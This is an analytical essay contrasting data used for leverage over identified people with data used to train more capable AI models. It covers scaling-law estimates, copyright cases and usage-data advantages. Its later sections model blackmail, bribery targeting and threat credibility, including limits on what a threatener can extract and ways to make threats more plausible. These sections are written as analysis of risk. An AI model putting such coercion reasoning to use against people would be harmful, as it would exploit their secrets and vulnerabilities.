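# Data that grants leverage over people versus data that improves AI capability

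## Two uses of the same data, and what counts as a strategic advantage

Data can add to its holder's power in two ways, and a single file can serve either purpose. Facts about particular people and organisations help the holder to coerce them, anticipate their actions or gain access to what they control. Large sets of examples help the holder to train a more capable artificial intelligence (AI) model, which can then do useful work unrelated to the people in the data.

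Five years of a senior government official's email comes to about 750,000 words, or a million tokens, the units of text a language model reads. If a foreign intelligence service obtained a copy, its analysts would read it. They might learn that the official dreads a coming audit, would like to become an ambassador before retiring, and can approve contracts up to a certain sum without a second signature. If a company that builds language models obtained the same archive, it would add it to a vastly larger collection of text and train a model on all of it, without anyone there reading the emails. The model would get slightly more practice at how people write memos, put off awkward requests and agree on meeting dates.

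The intelligence service uses the archive as *leverage data*, which is information about identified people or organisations used to coerce, outguess, tempt, persuade or gain access to them. The company uses it as *capability data*, which are examples used to train a model to perform better on tasks in general. Both terms describe how data is used, so one holder could use the same archive as both. Data can be used for leverage even when a computer does the reading. A service that has a language model search the emails for signs of debt is using them for leverage. So is a service that trains a small model to predict how this official will answer a given request, because the aim is still to outguess one person.

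American policy already recognises both uses. *Executive Order 14117* (Biden, 2024) ordered limits on the transfer of Americans' bulk personal data to certain foreign countries. It warned that those countries could build profiles of federal employees for blackmail and espionage, and could also use bulk data to create and refine AI. An export rule can treat the two dangers together, since keeping the data in the country addresses both, but they have to be separated to judge how much power the data confers. *DOGE threat* (Stanger, 2025) claims that government data would give an AI company extraordinary power, and the evidence needed to support that claim depends on whether the power is a hold over citizens or a better model.

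### Training, context and copies

Training sets the numbers inside a model. In the basic form of training, a program has the model predict what comes next in a passage of text, then adjusts the numbers to make the next prediction slightly better, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. Context is the text available to the model when it is used, such as a question or an attached document. A model can find the email about the audit and list who received it if the official's archive is in its context. Training on a larger dataset that includes the archive usually gives the archive little more than a faint influence on the model's general behavior. Using data for leverage therefore tends to involve putting it in a model's context or having a person read it, while using data to improve capability involves training.

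Economists call a good *rival* if one person's use of it leaves less for everyone else. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2019) gives the examples of a kilogram of rice and an hour of an accountant's time. Data is *non-rival* because any number of parties can use it at once without using it up. A million labelled photographs will train a second firm's software as well as they trained the first firm's.

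The fact that data is non-rival in use doesn't determine its value. A racing tip is also non-rival, since the person who repeats it still has it, but the odds shorten as more people bet on it. Information like this is *rival in value*, meaning that anyone can copy it, but it is worth less to each holder as more parties hold or act on it.

Data is *exclusive* when one party holds it and secrecy, law or cost keeps others out. Non-rival data can still be exclusive, like a file on a locked server that a thousand firms could use at once if they had access. Jones and Tonetti think data is easier to keep exclusive than ideas are, because engineers take what they know with them when they change jobs, whereas a firm can encrypt a large dataset and monitor who uses it. They observe that machine learning methods are public, while each maker of self-driving cars gathers its own driving data and keeps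 it private. In *Consumers should own their data*, Jones and Tonetti also describe people as paying for Gmail partly by handing over exclusive rights to the data they provide.

### The anonymity test

Removing identities from the data shows the difference between the two uses. If every name, address, department, job title and other identifying detail were blanked out of the official's archive, the company would lose very little, because a tactful refusal is just as good a training example without the recipient's name. The intelligence service would lose nearly everything, because it would know only that someone dreads an audit, and not whom to threaten or tempt.

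Economists have drawn a similar line. Jones and Tonetti (2020), in the slides for a talk on their paper, treat data as a factor of production that helps make a product better, and they note that it can be useful "even if anonymous". Their standard example is the data that trains a machine-learning system, such as software for medical detection or voice recognition. They leave out data that helps a firm or a consumer make a better-informed decision, as well as price discrimination, which means charging each buyer what that buyer will bear. The 2019 paper gives two examples of what the model omits: a firm that learns how sensitive individual customers are to price, and an insurer that refuses people with high health risks. In both, the firm gains by knowing something about the particular person it is dealing with. Their conclusions about the benefits of sharing data therefore apply to capability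 data, and extending them to the intelligence service's copy of the archive would require a further argument.

*The Empirical Impact of Data Sanitization on Language Models* (Pal, Bhargava and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment close to this test. The researchers used software to strip names, places, organisations, dates, identifying numbers and titles of creative works from several standard datasets, then further trained two small language models on either the original or the stripped text. Training and testing on stripped text lowered performance by less than 2.2% on average. One of the models judged whether film reviews were favourable with 93.7% accuracy on either version. The exception was question answering, where the same model's score fell from 74.9 to 57.7 on a task that requires finding the answer to a question inside a passage.

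The team also put stripped text in the context of larger models, without further training, which is closer to what an analyst with a redacted archive would face. On questions that require reasoning about the details of a paragraph, the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of that year, dropped from 92.1 to 54.2. When the researchers hid only names, places and organisations and left the dates in, it scored 79.3. Much of the drop in score depended on whether the missing detail was needed to answer the question, and an intelligence officer asking about the archive nearly always needs the name.

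These results are consistent with the test but don't quite prove it. Pal and colleagues used models that were small and old even then and tuned them for particular tasks, whereas the company in the example is training a general model. They also didn't try training on stripped text and testing on ordinary text, because they foresaw no real-world use for that pairing. It is the pairing that matters for a company that strips its training data and then sells a model to the public. The earlier *KLUE* (2021), which introduced a set of Korean language tests, gives some reason for caution. It reported a trade-off between removing personal information from the text a model first learns from and how well the model performs. The project settled for replacing sixteen types of personal information that simple pattern-matching could find.

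Commercial practice is consistent with the test. Rules restrict the use of identifiable information for training AI, and many organisations have responded by training on anonymised data instead, according to the law firm Baker Donelson's *DOJ Final Rule Applies to Anonymized, Pseudonymized, and De-Identified Data*. This suggests that names don't provide most of the data's value for training, whereas blackmail would probably not work without them.

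The test assumes that nobody in the data can be identified, and deleting the name column seldom ensures that. The US Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), the rule that carries out Biden's order, describes how journalists obtained 3.6 billion location points, with advertising identifiers, from a data broker. They used the points to build movement profiles of tens of thousands of military and national security officials, then worked out the officials' names and where they lived and worked. Such a dataset is leverage data for anyone willing to do that work. The official's archive would be just as hard to anonymize, since a reader who knew the ministry could probably identify its author from the meetings alone.

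### Predicting a whole population

One use is hard to place on either side of the division. Suppose a government holds the health, spending or location records of millions of people in another country, truly anonymised, and uses them to predict how that population will behave, such as which regions would run short of a drug first or how households would respond to a jump in fuel prices. This seems to pass the anonymity test as a capability use, even though the government is plainly trying to outguess somebody.

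The Justice Department's rule addresses this possibility by covering bulk personal data even when the holder has anonymised it. One reason is the risk that someone will re-identify the people. Another is that, by the department's account, a sample of no more than 10 percent is enough to draw conclusions about an entire population. An even smaller share can be enough, because the precision of a random sample depends mainly on how many people are in it and hardly at all on the size of the country. A few thousand people are enough for many purposes if they are typical of the population, though the people in a broker's files may not be.

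Prediction of this kind resembles the leverage use, and a small change to the test shows why. The test should remove from the records whatever identifies the *target*, which here is the population. If the country's name and everything that would reveal it were deleted, the forecast would be useless, for the same reason that the email archive without names was useless to the intelligence service. The same holds for organisations. The rule describes how reporters from *WIRED* bought phone location data and tracked up to 189 devices inside Büchel, a German air base that reportedly stores American nuclear weapons. They could map the main entrances and exits of the bases they studied. An intruder could use such a map without knowing any soldier's name, but would need to know which base it showed.

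By contrast, if a hospital software firm used the anonymised health records to train a diagnostic program that worked on patients anywhere, it would be improving AI capability. The records would keep most of their value for this purpose even if their country of origin were removed.

Still, leverage over a population is more limited than leverage over a person. A government can use statistics about a population to predict what people will do or to aim a message at many of them at once, but not to blackmail anyone.

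### Strategic and decisive advantage

Claims about data and power usually lead to a claim about advantage, and advantages vary greatly in size. From here on, a *strategic advantage* means a lead that lets its holder get its way against rivals who resist. A firm that sells more because it knows its customers well has a commercial advantage but not a strategic one, because nobody was resisting it.

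A *decisive strategic advantage* is far larger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2014, when writing about what might happen if one AI project pulled ahead of all others. He defined it as a lead, in technology and in other respects, large enough to let the project "achieve complete world domination". The definition concerns what the holder could do, and Bostrom discusses separately whether the holder would do it. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short reference entry on the EA Forum, adds two qualifications. Whether a technology gives such an advantage depends on the circumstances, so one sufficient to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. Domination may also require much more than the ability to threaten destruction, since it may require that no existing or future attack could dislodge the holder.

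The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet test of 1949. This was clearly a strategic advantage, but it did not lead to world domination, either because four years and a small stock of bombs were not enough or because the United States did not try. Bostrom lists six strategic technologies from the nuclear and space races in which the leader was between about one month and about five years ahead of the nearest follower. He argues that the size of the lead depends partly on how fast the source of the leader's advantage spreads to others.

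Whether either kind of data could produce an advantage on this scale, or a smaller one, depends on four questions. The answer to each is different for the two holders of the official's email.

The intelligence service gains the cooperation of one official, or at least a good guess at that official's next move, on the matters the official controls. The company gains whatever improvement a million more tokens make to a model's performance, multiplied across all the model's uses.

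Both holders have to consider who else can have the data, since others could copy their files. The service has to worry about how a second blackmailer would affect its position, and about the official finding out. The company has to ask whether its competitors have the same text, or different text from which a model could learn the same things.

A convenient measure of how long data stays valuable is its *half-life*, the time in which it loses half its value for a stated use. The use must be stated because the same data can lose its value for one purpose and keep it for another. The official's fear of the audit is worth nothing to a blackmailer once the audit is over, but the emails about it are still good examples of anxious prose.

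The holder of an advantage that looks small may be able to exchange it for a larger one. The official might be able to sign over access to a national database, and a company with a better model can sell it and spend the proceeds on computing power or more data of either kind.

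## How training data makes a model more capable, and what one person's records add

Suppose a company is training a model on the official's archive, which contains the sentence "The audit starts on Monday 3 March, so please send the accounts by the Friday before, 28 February." When the training program reaches "28", the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program then calculates a penalty called the *loss*, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave "February" a probability of 50%, the loss is 0.69 *nats*. At 90% it is 0.11, and at 100% it is zero.

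The program then works out how each of the model's adjustable numbers, its *parameters*, contributed to the penalty, and shifts each one slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. A large model has many billions of parameters, and the program goes through trillions of tokens.

The model learns the calendar without anyone programming it in. Parameters that capture the order of the months lower the loss on this sentence and on every other document with dates in it, so training keeps reinforcing them. Knowing that the official dreaded the audit helps predict almost nothing outside the archive, and training on other people's text soon changes the same parameters in other ways. Over a large and varied collection, the patterns that survive are mostly those that many documents share, such as grammar, arithmetic, common facts and the usual structure of an argument or a computer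 program. A model can use these patterns on questions that appear nowhere in its training text.

A model's range of skills depends on the range of its training data. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) gives the example of an image model whose training data included no bridge but the Golden Gate. Asked for a bridge, it would probably draw an orange-red suspension bridge. The order decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. A Meta witness in the case said that a model trained only on social media posts would be poor at writing computer code.

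### The scaling law

To measure what more text is worth, researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of it and compare the losses. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, did this with more than 400 models, which had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They found that a short formula, known as a scaling law, fitted the results:

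L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the average loss per token at the end of pre-training, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because what people write is not fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

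The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model the team then trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, they give a loss of about 1.94 (1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16). Chinchilla did better on most tests than Gopher, a model four times its size trained with the same computing power on far less text. This led many developers to adopt a rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers now often go far beyond this ratio on purpose, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

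Because D is raised to a small power, extra text brings steeply diminishing returns. With the 2022 constants, a developer needs about twelve times as much text to halve the third term.

The formula still held, but its constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, a paper from the research group Epoch AI, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points by reading the positions and colours of dots in a published graph. Their own fit gave B = 2,085 and β = 0.37, among other changes. They traced the discrepancy to two mistakes. The 2022 paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the third term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best answer, as the original team confirmed. The old constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the corrected ones imply roughly 20, in line with how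 Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla.

### Adding the official's emails

The formula gives an estimate of what the official's million tokens would add to a training collection of 15 trillion, about the amount Meta reported using for Llama 3 in 2024. For a small addition ΔD, the fall in loss is approximately

β × (B/D^β) × (ΔD/D)

With the 2022 constants, D^β is about 4,890, so the third term is 410.7/4,890, or 0.084 nats. Multiplying that by β gives 0.0235. The archive enlarges the collection by one part in 15 million, so the loss falls by 0.0235/15,000,000, or about 1.6 billionths of a nat. With the corrected constants, the loss falls by half as much.

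| Constants | B | β | Fall in loss from the archive (billionths of a nat) | Fall in loss from doubling all 15 trillion tokens (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, as printed | 410.7 | 0.28 | 1.57 | 0.015 |
| 2022, unrounded | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 1.37 | 0.013 |
| 2024 correction | 2,085.43 | 0.3658 | 0.77 | 0.007 |

A fall of 1.6 billionths of a nat per token means the improved model would give a new million-token text a probability about 0.16% higher than before, a difference no benchmark could detect.

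The calculation extrapolates the formula well beyond its evidence, since 15 trillion tokens is thirty times the largest amount in the 2022 experiments. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the method as widely used, but *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula that, in one comparison, had less than half the error of the 2022 formula when predicting the effect of more data. The constants also depend on the training text. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports a data exponent of 0.87 for Cosmopedia, a collection of machine-written textbooks and stories, and 0.52 for a fit on RedPajama, which is mostly web text. These problems could change the answer by a large factor, but the archive would still be one part in 15 million of the collection.

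The more serious assumption is that every token is average. The official's emails might be worse than average, because email archives are full of signatures and quoted replies, or better, because candid writing from inside a ministry is rare on the public web. Even if each of the official's tokens reduced loss as much as a thousand ordinary ones, loss would fall by only 1.6 millionths of a nat, about one nine-thousandth of the gain from doubling the collection.

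Some tokens matter far more than others, however. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (Li, Yuan and Xu, 2026) describes a case at the Chinese company Baidu in which further training cut a model's score on a set of hard reasoning tasks by almost half. The model often reached the right answer but kept writing, because the training program had been ignoring errors on the token that marks the end of a text. When the researchers had the program count those errors again, the score rose from 25 to 66 with no change to the data. A model's average loss per token is therefore a poor guide to its ability on a particular task, and a small amount of text could matter a great deal if it supplied something the model lacked.

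### One book among hundreds of thousands

*Kadrey v. Meta* produced rare evidence about how much a single work contributes, although it came from Meta, which had an interest in showing that the contribution was small. *Vanity Fair* reported that, according to an expert witness for Meta, one book in pre-training changed a model's performance on standard benchmarks by less than 0.06%, which was no different from noise. In its *Reply in Support of Its Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), Meta cites a declaration by Ungar, one of its witnesses, for the claim that any individual book makes an "infinitesimally small and negligible contribution", and says the plaintiffs offered no direct rebuttal.

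The 0.06% figure more plausibly reflects the limit of what the experiment could detect than the value of a book. If the last book added raised the score by that much, and earlier books helped at least as much, about 1,700 books would account for the model's entire score, but developers train on hundreds of thousands. The computer scientist Nick Vincent, who discussed the figure in an April 2025 post, passes on a warning from the researcher Lucas Beyer that the result of such a test depends on model size, training length and random variation between runs.

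Vincent's own objection is that the value of data depends on how it is grouped. Measuring one book at a time makes sense if each author bargains alone, but the answer changes if authors bargain together. At the extreme, everyone who wrote the training data could claim credit for the whole model. Vincent would rather measure the value of data from whole firms or economic sectors. The facts of the case support him, because books as a class were worth a great deal to Meta even though one book could be worth almost nothing. According to the District Court, Meta's staff considered books some of the best training data available because they are well written and stay coherent over long passages, and the company's head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences.

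Grouping has the same effect in the email example. Three million officials with archives of the same size would supply three trillion tokens, enough to enlarge the original collection by a fifth. If their emails were average text, the loss would fall by about 0.004 nats according to the 2022 constants, or about 0.002 according to the corrected ones. A developer might well want this modest improvement, but three trillion tokens of average text from any other source would also provide it.

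Training on a book may improve a model's knowledge of that book much more than its general ability. In *Cloze Encounters*, Jia and Nagaraj (2025) asked leading models to fill in a name missing from a passage, using books that were in Books3, a pirated collection, and books that were not. The law professor Matthew Sag reports in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance* that a book's inclusion in Books3 improved the performance of some models by 21–23%, but he objects that this test defines performance very narrowly. The result is therefore weak evidence that pirated books make models better in general. It does suggest that training on a text can leave specific traces of it, which matters if somebody wants to learn about the people in the text. These traces can be faint. In the Kadrey case, neither side's expert could get Llama to reproduce more than about 50 tokens from any of the authors' books,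 though Meta had trained the models to avoid doing so.

*The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2019) examined how the accuracy of Amazon's sales forecasts changed with the amount of data. Forecasts for a product improved as Amazon accumulated more weeks of sales for it, though each extra week helped less. Adding more products to a category generally made little difference. Sales forecasting is a much narrower task than writing or reasoning, and language models clearly do transfer what they learn from one kind of text to another. But the result fits the contrast between the intelligence service and the company. A longer record of one official will probably help predict what that official does, but do little for predictions about anyone else.

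### Where small amounts of data matter

The scaling law describes pre-training. In post-training, when developers shape how a model uses what it has already learned, a collection the size of the official's archive can have a visible effect if its contents are well chosen. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) further trained a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, about 750,000 tokens. Human judges rated its answers as equal to or better than those of GPT-4, then the leading model, in 43% of comparisons. The researchers argued that pre-training had already supplied nearly all of the model's knowledge, and that the examples mainly taught it how to present an answer. If they are right, the examples were valuable because the model had already been trained on a trillion or more tokens.

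A developer can get more training from a small amount of data when the tasks have checkable answers. The developer needs only a set of problems and a way to test the answers, such as known solutions in mathematics or a program that runs the model's code. The model attempts each problem many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that succeeded. The model writes its own training text, so one good problem can yield many examples. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) credits this method with large improvements in reasoning in systems such as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025.

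Choosing examples to suit a model's weaknesses can help even when the amount of data stays the same. In another experiment, Li and colleagues worked with a model that was very weak at the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for secondary school students. They sorted the problems by the operations needed to solve them, such as keeping track of constraints or checking boundary cases, and found the combinations on which the model failed most often. They then selected machine-written examples that used those combinations, without increasing the total. Given 128 attempts at each problem, the model had solved two of the 30 problems from 2025 and none from 2026 before the change, and it solved eight from each year afterwards. Those results are still poor by 2026 standards, especially with so many attempts allowed.

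Records of real work are useful when they show how a task ended. *Echo* describes a system built at Tencent that learns from programmers using an AI code-completion tool. When the tool makes a suggestion, the system records the text before and after the cursor. It then follows what the programmer writes in that gap, and treats the code that remains when the programmer moves on as the correct answer. A second language model trims this code to the length of a single suggestion, and further checks remove unreliable examples. Training on the remaining examples raised the share of suggestions that programmers accepted from 25.7% to 35.7%.

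The official's archive contains some material of this kind. A draft reply followed by the version the minister approved would be a useful example of how to write to the public, and a few hundred such pairs might noticeably improve a model that drafts government letters. Most of the archive would be less useful, because an email rarely records whether the decision in it was good.

### The supply of text and what developers pay for

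Developers have already collected much of the text that is easy to get. Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues (2025) wrote in *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* that companies had already drawn on publicly accessible online data and were quietly changing their terms of service to train on more of their users' data. Messages on the major encrypted services were still off limits at the time.

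Even developers who have collected the public web may still have public text left to use. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimated that there were about 300 trillion tokens of public text written by people, twenty times the collection in the email example. It projected that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. A great deal of this text is poor or repetitive, so good text could run short well before the total does. Developers therefore already have a reason to look for private text in bulk.

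Developers can't buy the training data they need one work at a time. Meta told the court that, according to its planning documents, an advanced model requires tens of trillions of high-quality tokens, which no reasonable licensing budget could provide. Authors usually hold the rights to their own books, so a developer would have to negotiate with hundreds of thousands of people over works that are individually worth very little to it. Meta described licensing as a "surgical lever" for obtaining fairly small amounts of data that it could not get any other way. It also acknowledged that big news publishers and online platforms such as Reddit are easier to deal with, because one company can supply a large volume of text.

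Meta was arguing that no market existed for the authors' books, so it had reason to stress the obstacles. Its economic expert still accepted that developers may pay for access to carefully selected or non-public data even when they need no copyright licence, and cited an agreement for access to public-domain court opinions. In such a deal, the buyer pays for convenience, selection or access. An archive of government emails would have some value of this kind because outsiders can't get it, but the value would come from a large collection, not from one official's mailbox.

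The largest payment in this area is a poor measure of what training data is worth. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, another authors' lawsuit. *How Kadrey seeks to become Bartz II* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) calls it the largest copyright settlement in American history. The judge had found that training on the books was fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. The settlement therefore reflects the legal cost of how Anthropic acquired the books, not how much they improved its models.

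### Whether usage data gives a lasting lead

If public text is running out and anyone can collect what remains, a company's best source of exclusive data may be its own users. Users of a popular product generate questions, corrections and abandoned attempts that competitors can't see. The company can use this data to improve its model, and a better model attracts more users, who generate more data. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, argues from economic theory that learning from use and feedback can produce increasing returns and strengthen the position of leading firms. The essay doesn't measure the size of the effect.

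In the Tencent experiment, Dong and colleagues report that performance improved as they added more data, with no sign of levelling off. If that continued, the company with the most users could keep pulling ahead. The gains also carried over to programmers outside Tencent, which suggests that the model had learned something about programming in general, not just the habits of Tencent's staff.

That second finding also weakens the case for a lasting lead. If the lessons are general, a competitor can train a model on them without Tencent's records, by using data from its own users or hiring programmers to produce similar examples. Dong and colleagues also emphasise that raw usage logs are noisy, so part of the gain comes from the method of cleaning them, which Tencent has now published. The scaling law gives some reason to expect the curve to flatten eventually, as it does for ordinary text,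 though corrections from users may not follow the same constants.

The experiment compared the new model with ones trained on static data. It did not test whether having more users gives a lasting lead over rivals with fewer. The acceptance rate is also an imperfect measure, since programmers can accept code that later proves wrong.

How long a lead lasts probably depends on how easily rivals can find substitutes for the leader's data. In mathematics and much of programming, a smaller company without any users can generate problems, check the answers automatically and train on the successes. A leader's records should matter more in work where only the person doing the job can tell a good result from a bad one, such as settling a complaint or drafting a letter for a minister to sign. Even there, a rival could pay experienced people to do the work and record their corrections, so the leader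 would keep its advantage only while it collected such examples faster or more cheaply than rivals could buy them.

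## How information about a person or organisation gives power over them

A foreign intelligence service that reads the official's emails could use them in four main ways. It could threaten to reveal whatever makes the official dread the audit, or offer to help the official become an ambassador. It could use what the emails reveal about the ministry's staff and procedures to get into its systems or buildings. It could also predict the official's decisions, such as how much the official would let the ministry pay for a contract. Threats and offers work only if the official cooperates, so the service has to make contact and risk exposure. The other two uses work best if the official never finds out. The service might also use the emails to make an argument more persuasive, which a later section covers.

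*Testimony to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform* (Schneier, 2025) describes many ways that government data could be used against people and organisations. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, was testifying about the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a Trump administration programme whose staff had gained access to databases across the federal government. Medical claims could reveal that a married politician had been treated for a sexually transmitted disease, and unusual transactions could point to a gambling problem. Tax returns would help an adversary find people to bribe, and regulators' files could expose a company's weaknesses to a competitor. In a war, an attacker might target the bank accounts of members of Congress and military leaders to distract them.

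Even ordinary facts can help someone coerce people. Schneier gives the example of using a home address or the name of a child's school to threaten a family. An adversary could also pressure an official through staff, relatives or friends. Records of where people have lived, worked and studied would help the adversary find these contacts.

Schneier was warning about what adversaries could do, and gave no example of anyone using the DOGE data for blackmail. As a precedent for the theft, he pointed to China's 2015 breach of the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's personnel agency. China obtained the forms that government employees fill in to apply for security clearances.

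### Anticipating an opponent's moves

Decision theorists measure the value of information by how much it improves a decision:

V = E[maxₐ E(u(a) | s)] − maxₐ E(u(a))

Here a is an action, u(a) is its payoff, s is the signal (whatever the holder learns), and E is the average over everything that remains uncertain. The formula is the average payoff when the holder sees the signal before choosing the best action, minus the payoff from the best action without it.

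Suppose the ministry wants to buy software that would cost a foreign supplier $6 million to provide. The supplier will make a single final offer. It believes the most the official will pay is equally likely to be $9 million or $11 million. If it asks for $9 million, it is certain to make a profit of $3 million. If it asks for $11 million, it makes $5 million half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of $2.5 million. Without more information, it should ask for $9 million.

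If the intelligence service passes on an email that states the ministry's limit, the supplier can ask for exactly that amount. Its average profit rises to $4 million, so the email is worth $1 million to the supplier. The whole gain comes from the ministry, which pays $2 million more whenever its limit is $11 million.

If the email only hinted at the limit, and such hints were right 80% of the time, its value would fall to $500,000. If they were right 60% of the time or less, it would be worth nothing, because the supplier would still do best to ask for $9 million whatever the hint was. Information has value in this sense only if it could change what the holder does, and the value grows with the size of the decision, so the same email about a stationery order would be worth very little.

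In the formula, V cannot be negative, because the holder can always ignore the signal. This assumes that the opponent doesn't react to the leak. An official who discovered it could change the limit, plant a false one or bar the supplier from bidding.

### Gaining access and finding what would tempt someone

Information that helps someone get into a system or building is worth roughly as much as whatever is inside. Schneier compares an intruder who can read a system but not change it to a thief who walks around a house taking photographs. The thief steals nothing on that visit but learns where the valuables are and how to get in later.

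The damage a thief can do also depends on how an organisation arranges its data. Schneier compares separate databases to an office building in which each person's key opens one room. If DOGE combined the databases, a thief with one stolen login could reach everything. A victim that discovers the theft can often end this kind of leverage by replacing the stolen credentials.

Information about what people want helps its holder decide whom to approach and what to offer. Suppose that an intelligence service gains 50 if an official accepts its offer and loses 10 if the official reports it. If one official in ten would accept and the rest would report the offer, approaching a random official has an average value of 0.1 × 50 − 0.9 × 10, or −4, so the service should approach nobody. If its files showed exactly who would accept, it could approach only those people and gain an average of 5 per official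 in the files.

Real files are much less reliable than that. The emails show that the official would like to be an ambassador, but not whether the official would betray the ministry for it. Still, an official who accepts the offer creates a new secret that the service can later threaten to disclose.

### The most a threat can extract

*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), a lecture first given in 1959, treats blackmail as a game in which the victim resists or complies and the threatener punishes or doesn't. A simple version of the game gives the largest demand that an official would meet. Let H be the harm the official would suffer from disclosure, and d the harm from meeting the demand, in the same units. Let q0 be the chance of disclosure if the official refuses, and q1 the chance if the official complies.

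Refusing costs the official q0·H on average. Complying costs d + q1·H, because the secret may still come out. The official therefore does better by complying only if

(q0 − q1)·H > d

Suppose disclosure would do the official harm of H = 100, and its probability is q0 = 0.8 if the official refuses the service's demand and q1 = 0.5 if the official complies. Refusing then means an expected loss of 80, and complying means an expected loss of 50 plus the demand, so the service can extract at most 30. If the official could be sure that complying would keep the service silent, the limit would be 80. If disclosure were equally likely either way, the official would have no reason to give up anything. Real people don't calculate this precisely, and someone who panics might agree to more than 30.

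Most thinking about threats concerns q0. Ellsberg observes that threats are hard to believe because carrying them out usually harms whoever made them. If the service published the emails, for example, it would lose its hold on the official and reveal that it had breached the ministry. Ellsberg suggests four ways to make a threat more plausible: making it impossible to back down, staking something that would be lost by backing down, leaving the victim unsure what would be rational, and appearing irrational. None of these makes a promise of silence more believable, and an official would have particular reason to doubt a promise from a blackmailer who seemed irrational.

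For coercion to work, the target has to believe both that defiance will bring punishment and that compliance will prevent it. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue that scholars of international relations have neglected the second belief, which depends on the coercer's assurances. They argue that power makes a state's threats more credible but its assurances less so, since a strong state can easily make another demand after the target complies.

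They tested this in 2018 with a survey of 1,028 Americans, who read about an imaginary crisis in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to islands that Japan administers. The researchers varied which side was militarily stronger in the region and whether China had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam. Respondents were more willing to give in when they found both the threat and the assurance credible. Chinese military superiority made the threat more believable and the assurance less so, while China's having kept the deal with Vietnam made the assurance more believable. The survey measured how the public responded to a story about states, so it is only indirect evidence about an official facing a blackmailer.

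### Why copies weaken a promise of silence

A blackmailer who holds a digital file can't prove that no other copies exist, whereas a victim who gets back a single incriminating letter can burn it. The official would have to rely on the service's word for as long as the secret mattered. Schneier describes a similar problem for a whole government. Because DOGE bypassed standard security practices, he writes, there was almost no way to establish what data people had copied or who had it. If someone else might also have the emails, the official has even less reason to comply.

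The service has a reason to stay silent after the official complies, since publishing the secret would end its leverage. This keeps q1 below 1, but the same leverage gives the service a reason to make further demands. If the official expects to lose 10 on average to later demands, the most the service can extract the first time falls from 30 to 20.

Ransomware shows how much it can matter whether victims believe that paying will end the threat. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the concluding chapter of a book by the political scientist Reid Pauly, describes the WannaCry attack of May 2017, which locked files on 230,000 computers. The attackers demanded $300 to $600 to unlock each computer. After a week only about 300 victims had paid, or just over 0.1%, and many doubted that paying would get their files back. Some victims probably had backups or didn't need the files, so doubt may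 not explain all of the refusals. But a ransomware victim who pays at least finds out whether the files open, whereas someone who pays to keep information secret never gets comparable proof that the threat is over.

Reputation could help, as it did for China in the survey, but a blackmailer will find it easier to become known for carrying out threats than for keeping promises. Other potential victims can see when a blackmailer publishes a secret because the victim refused, but nobody else finds out when a victim complies and the blackmailer stays silent.

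Complying can also make the victim more vulnerable. An official who feared an audit and then signed a contract for a foreign intelligence service has committed a much more serious offence. If this raised H from 100 to 300 and the probabilities stayed the same, the service could now extract up to 90. An official who foresaw this would have more reason to refuse the first demand, while one who didn't could become trapped. Similarly, Pauly argues that states refuse demands when they think conceding would incriminate them and invite more punishment. He found that in the 1990s Iraq designed its admissions about its weapons programmes to reveal no more than its leaders thought their opponents already knew.

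These difficulties may help explain why even strong states often fail at coercion. Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* puts their success rate at about a third.

### What the official can deliver

The compliance condition limits how much the official will give up, but the service may gain far more than the official loses. Approving a contract might mean a loss of 20 for the official, mostly from the risk of getting caught, and a gain of thousands for the service. As Schneier told Congress, "The more powerful the person, the more valuable the coercion." A junior clerk might be just as frightened of disclosure and just as willing to accept a loss of 30, yet have nothing the service wants.

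The archive's value therefore depends on a few sentences and on the official's job. Perhaps a hundred of its 750,000 words reveal anything the service could use. The rest might help the service check and interpret those sentences, but another 750,000 words of routine correspondence would add little. A more senior official's emails could be worth far more, even in a much smaller archive.

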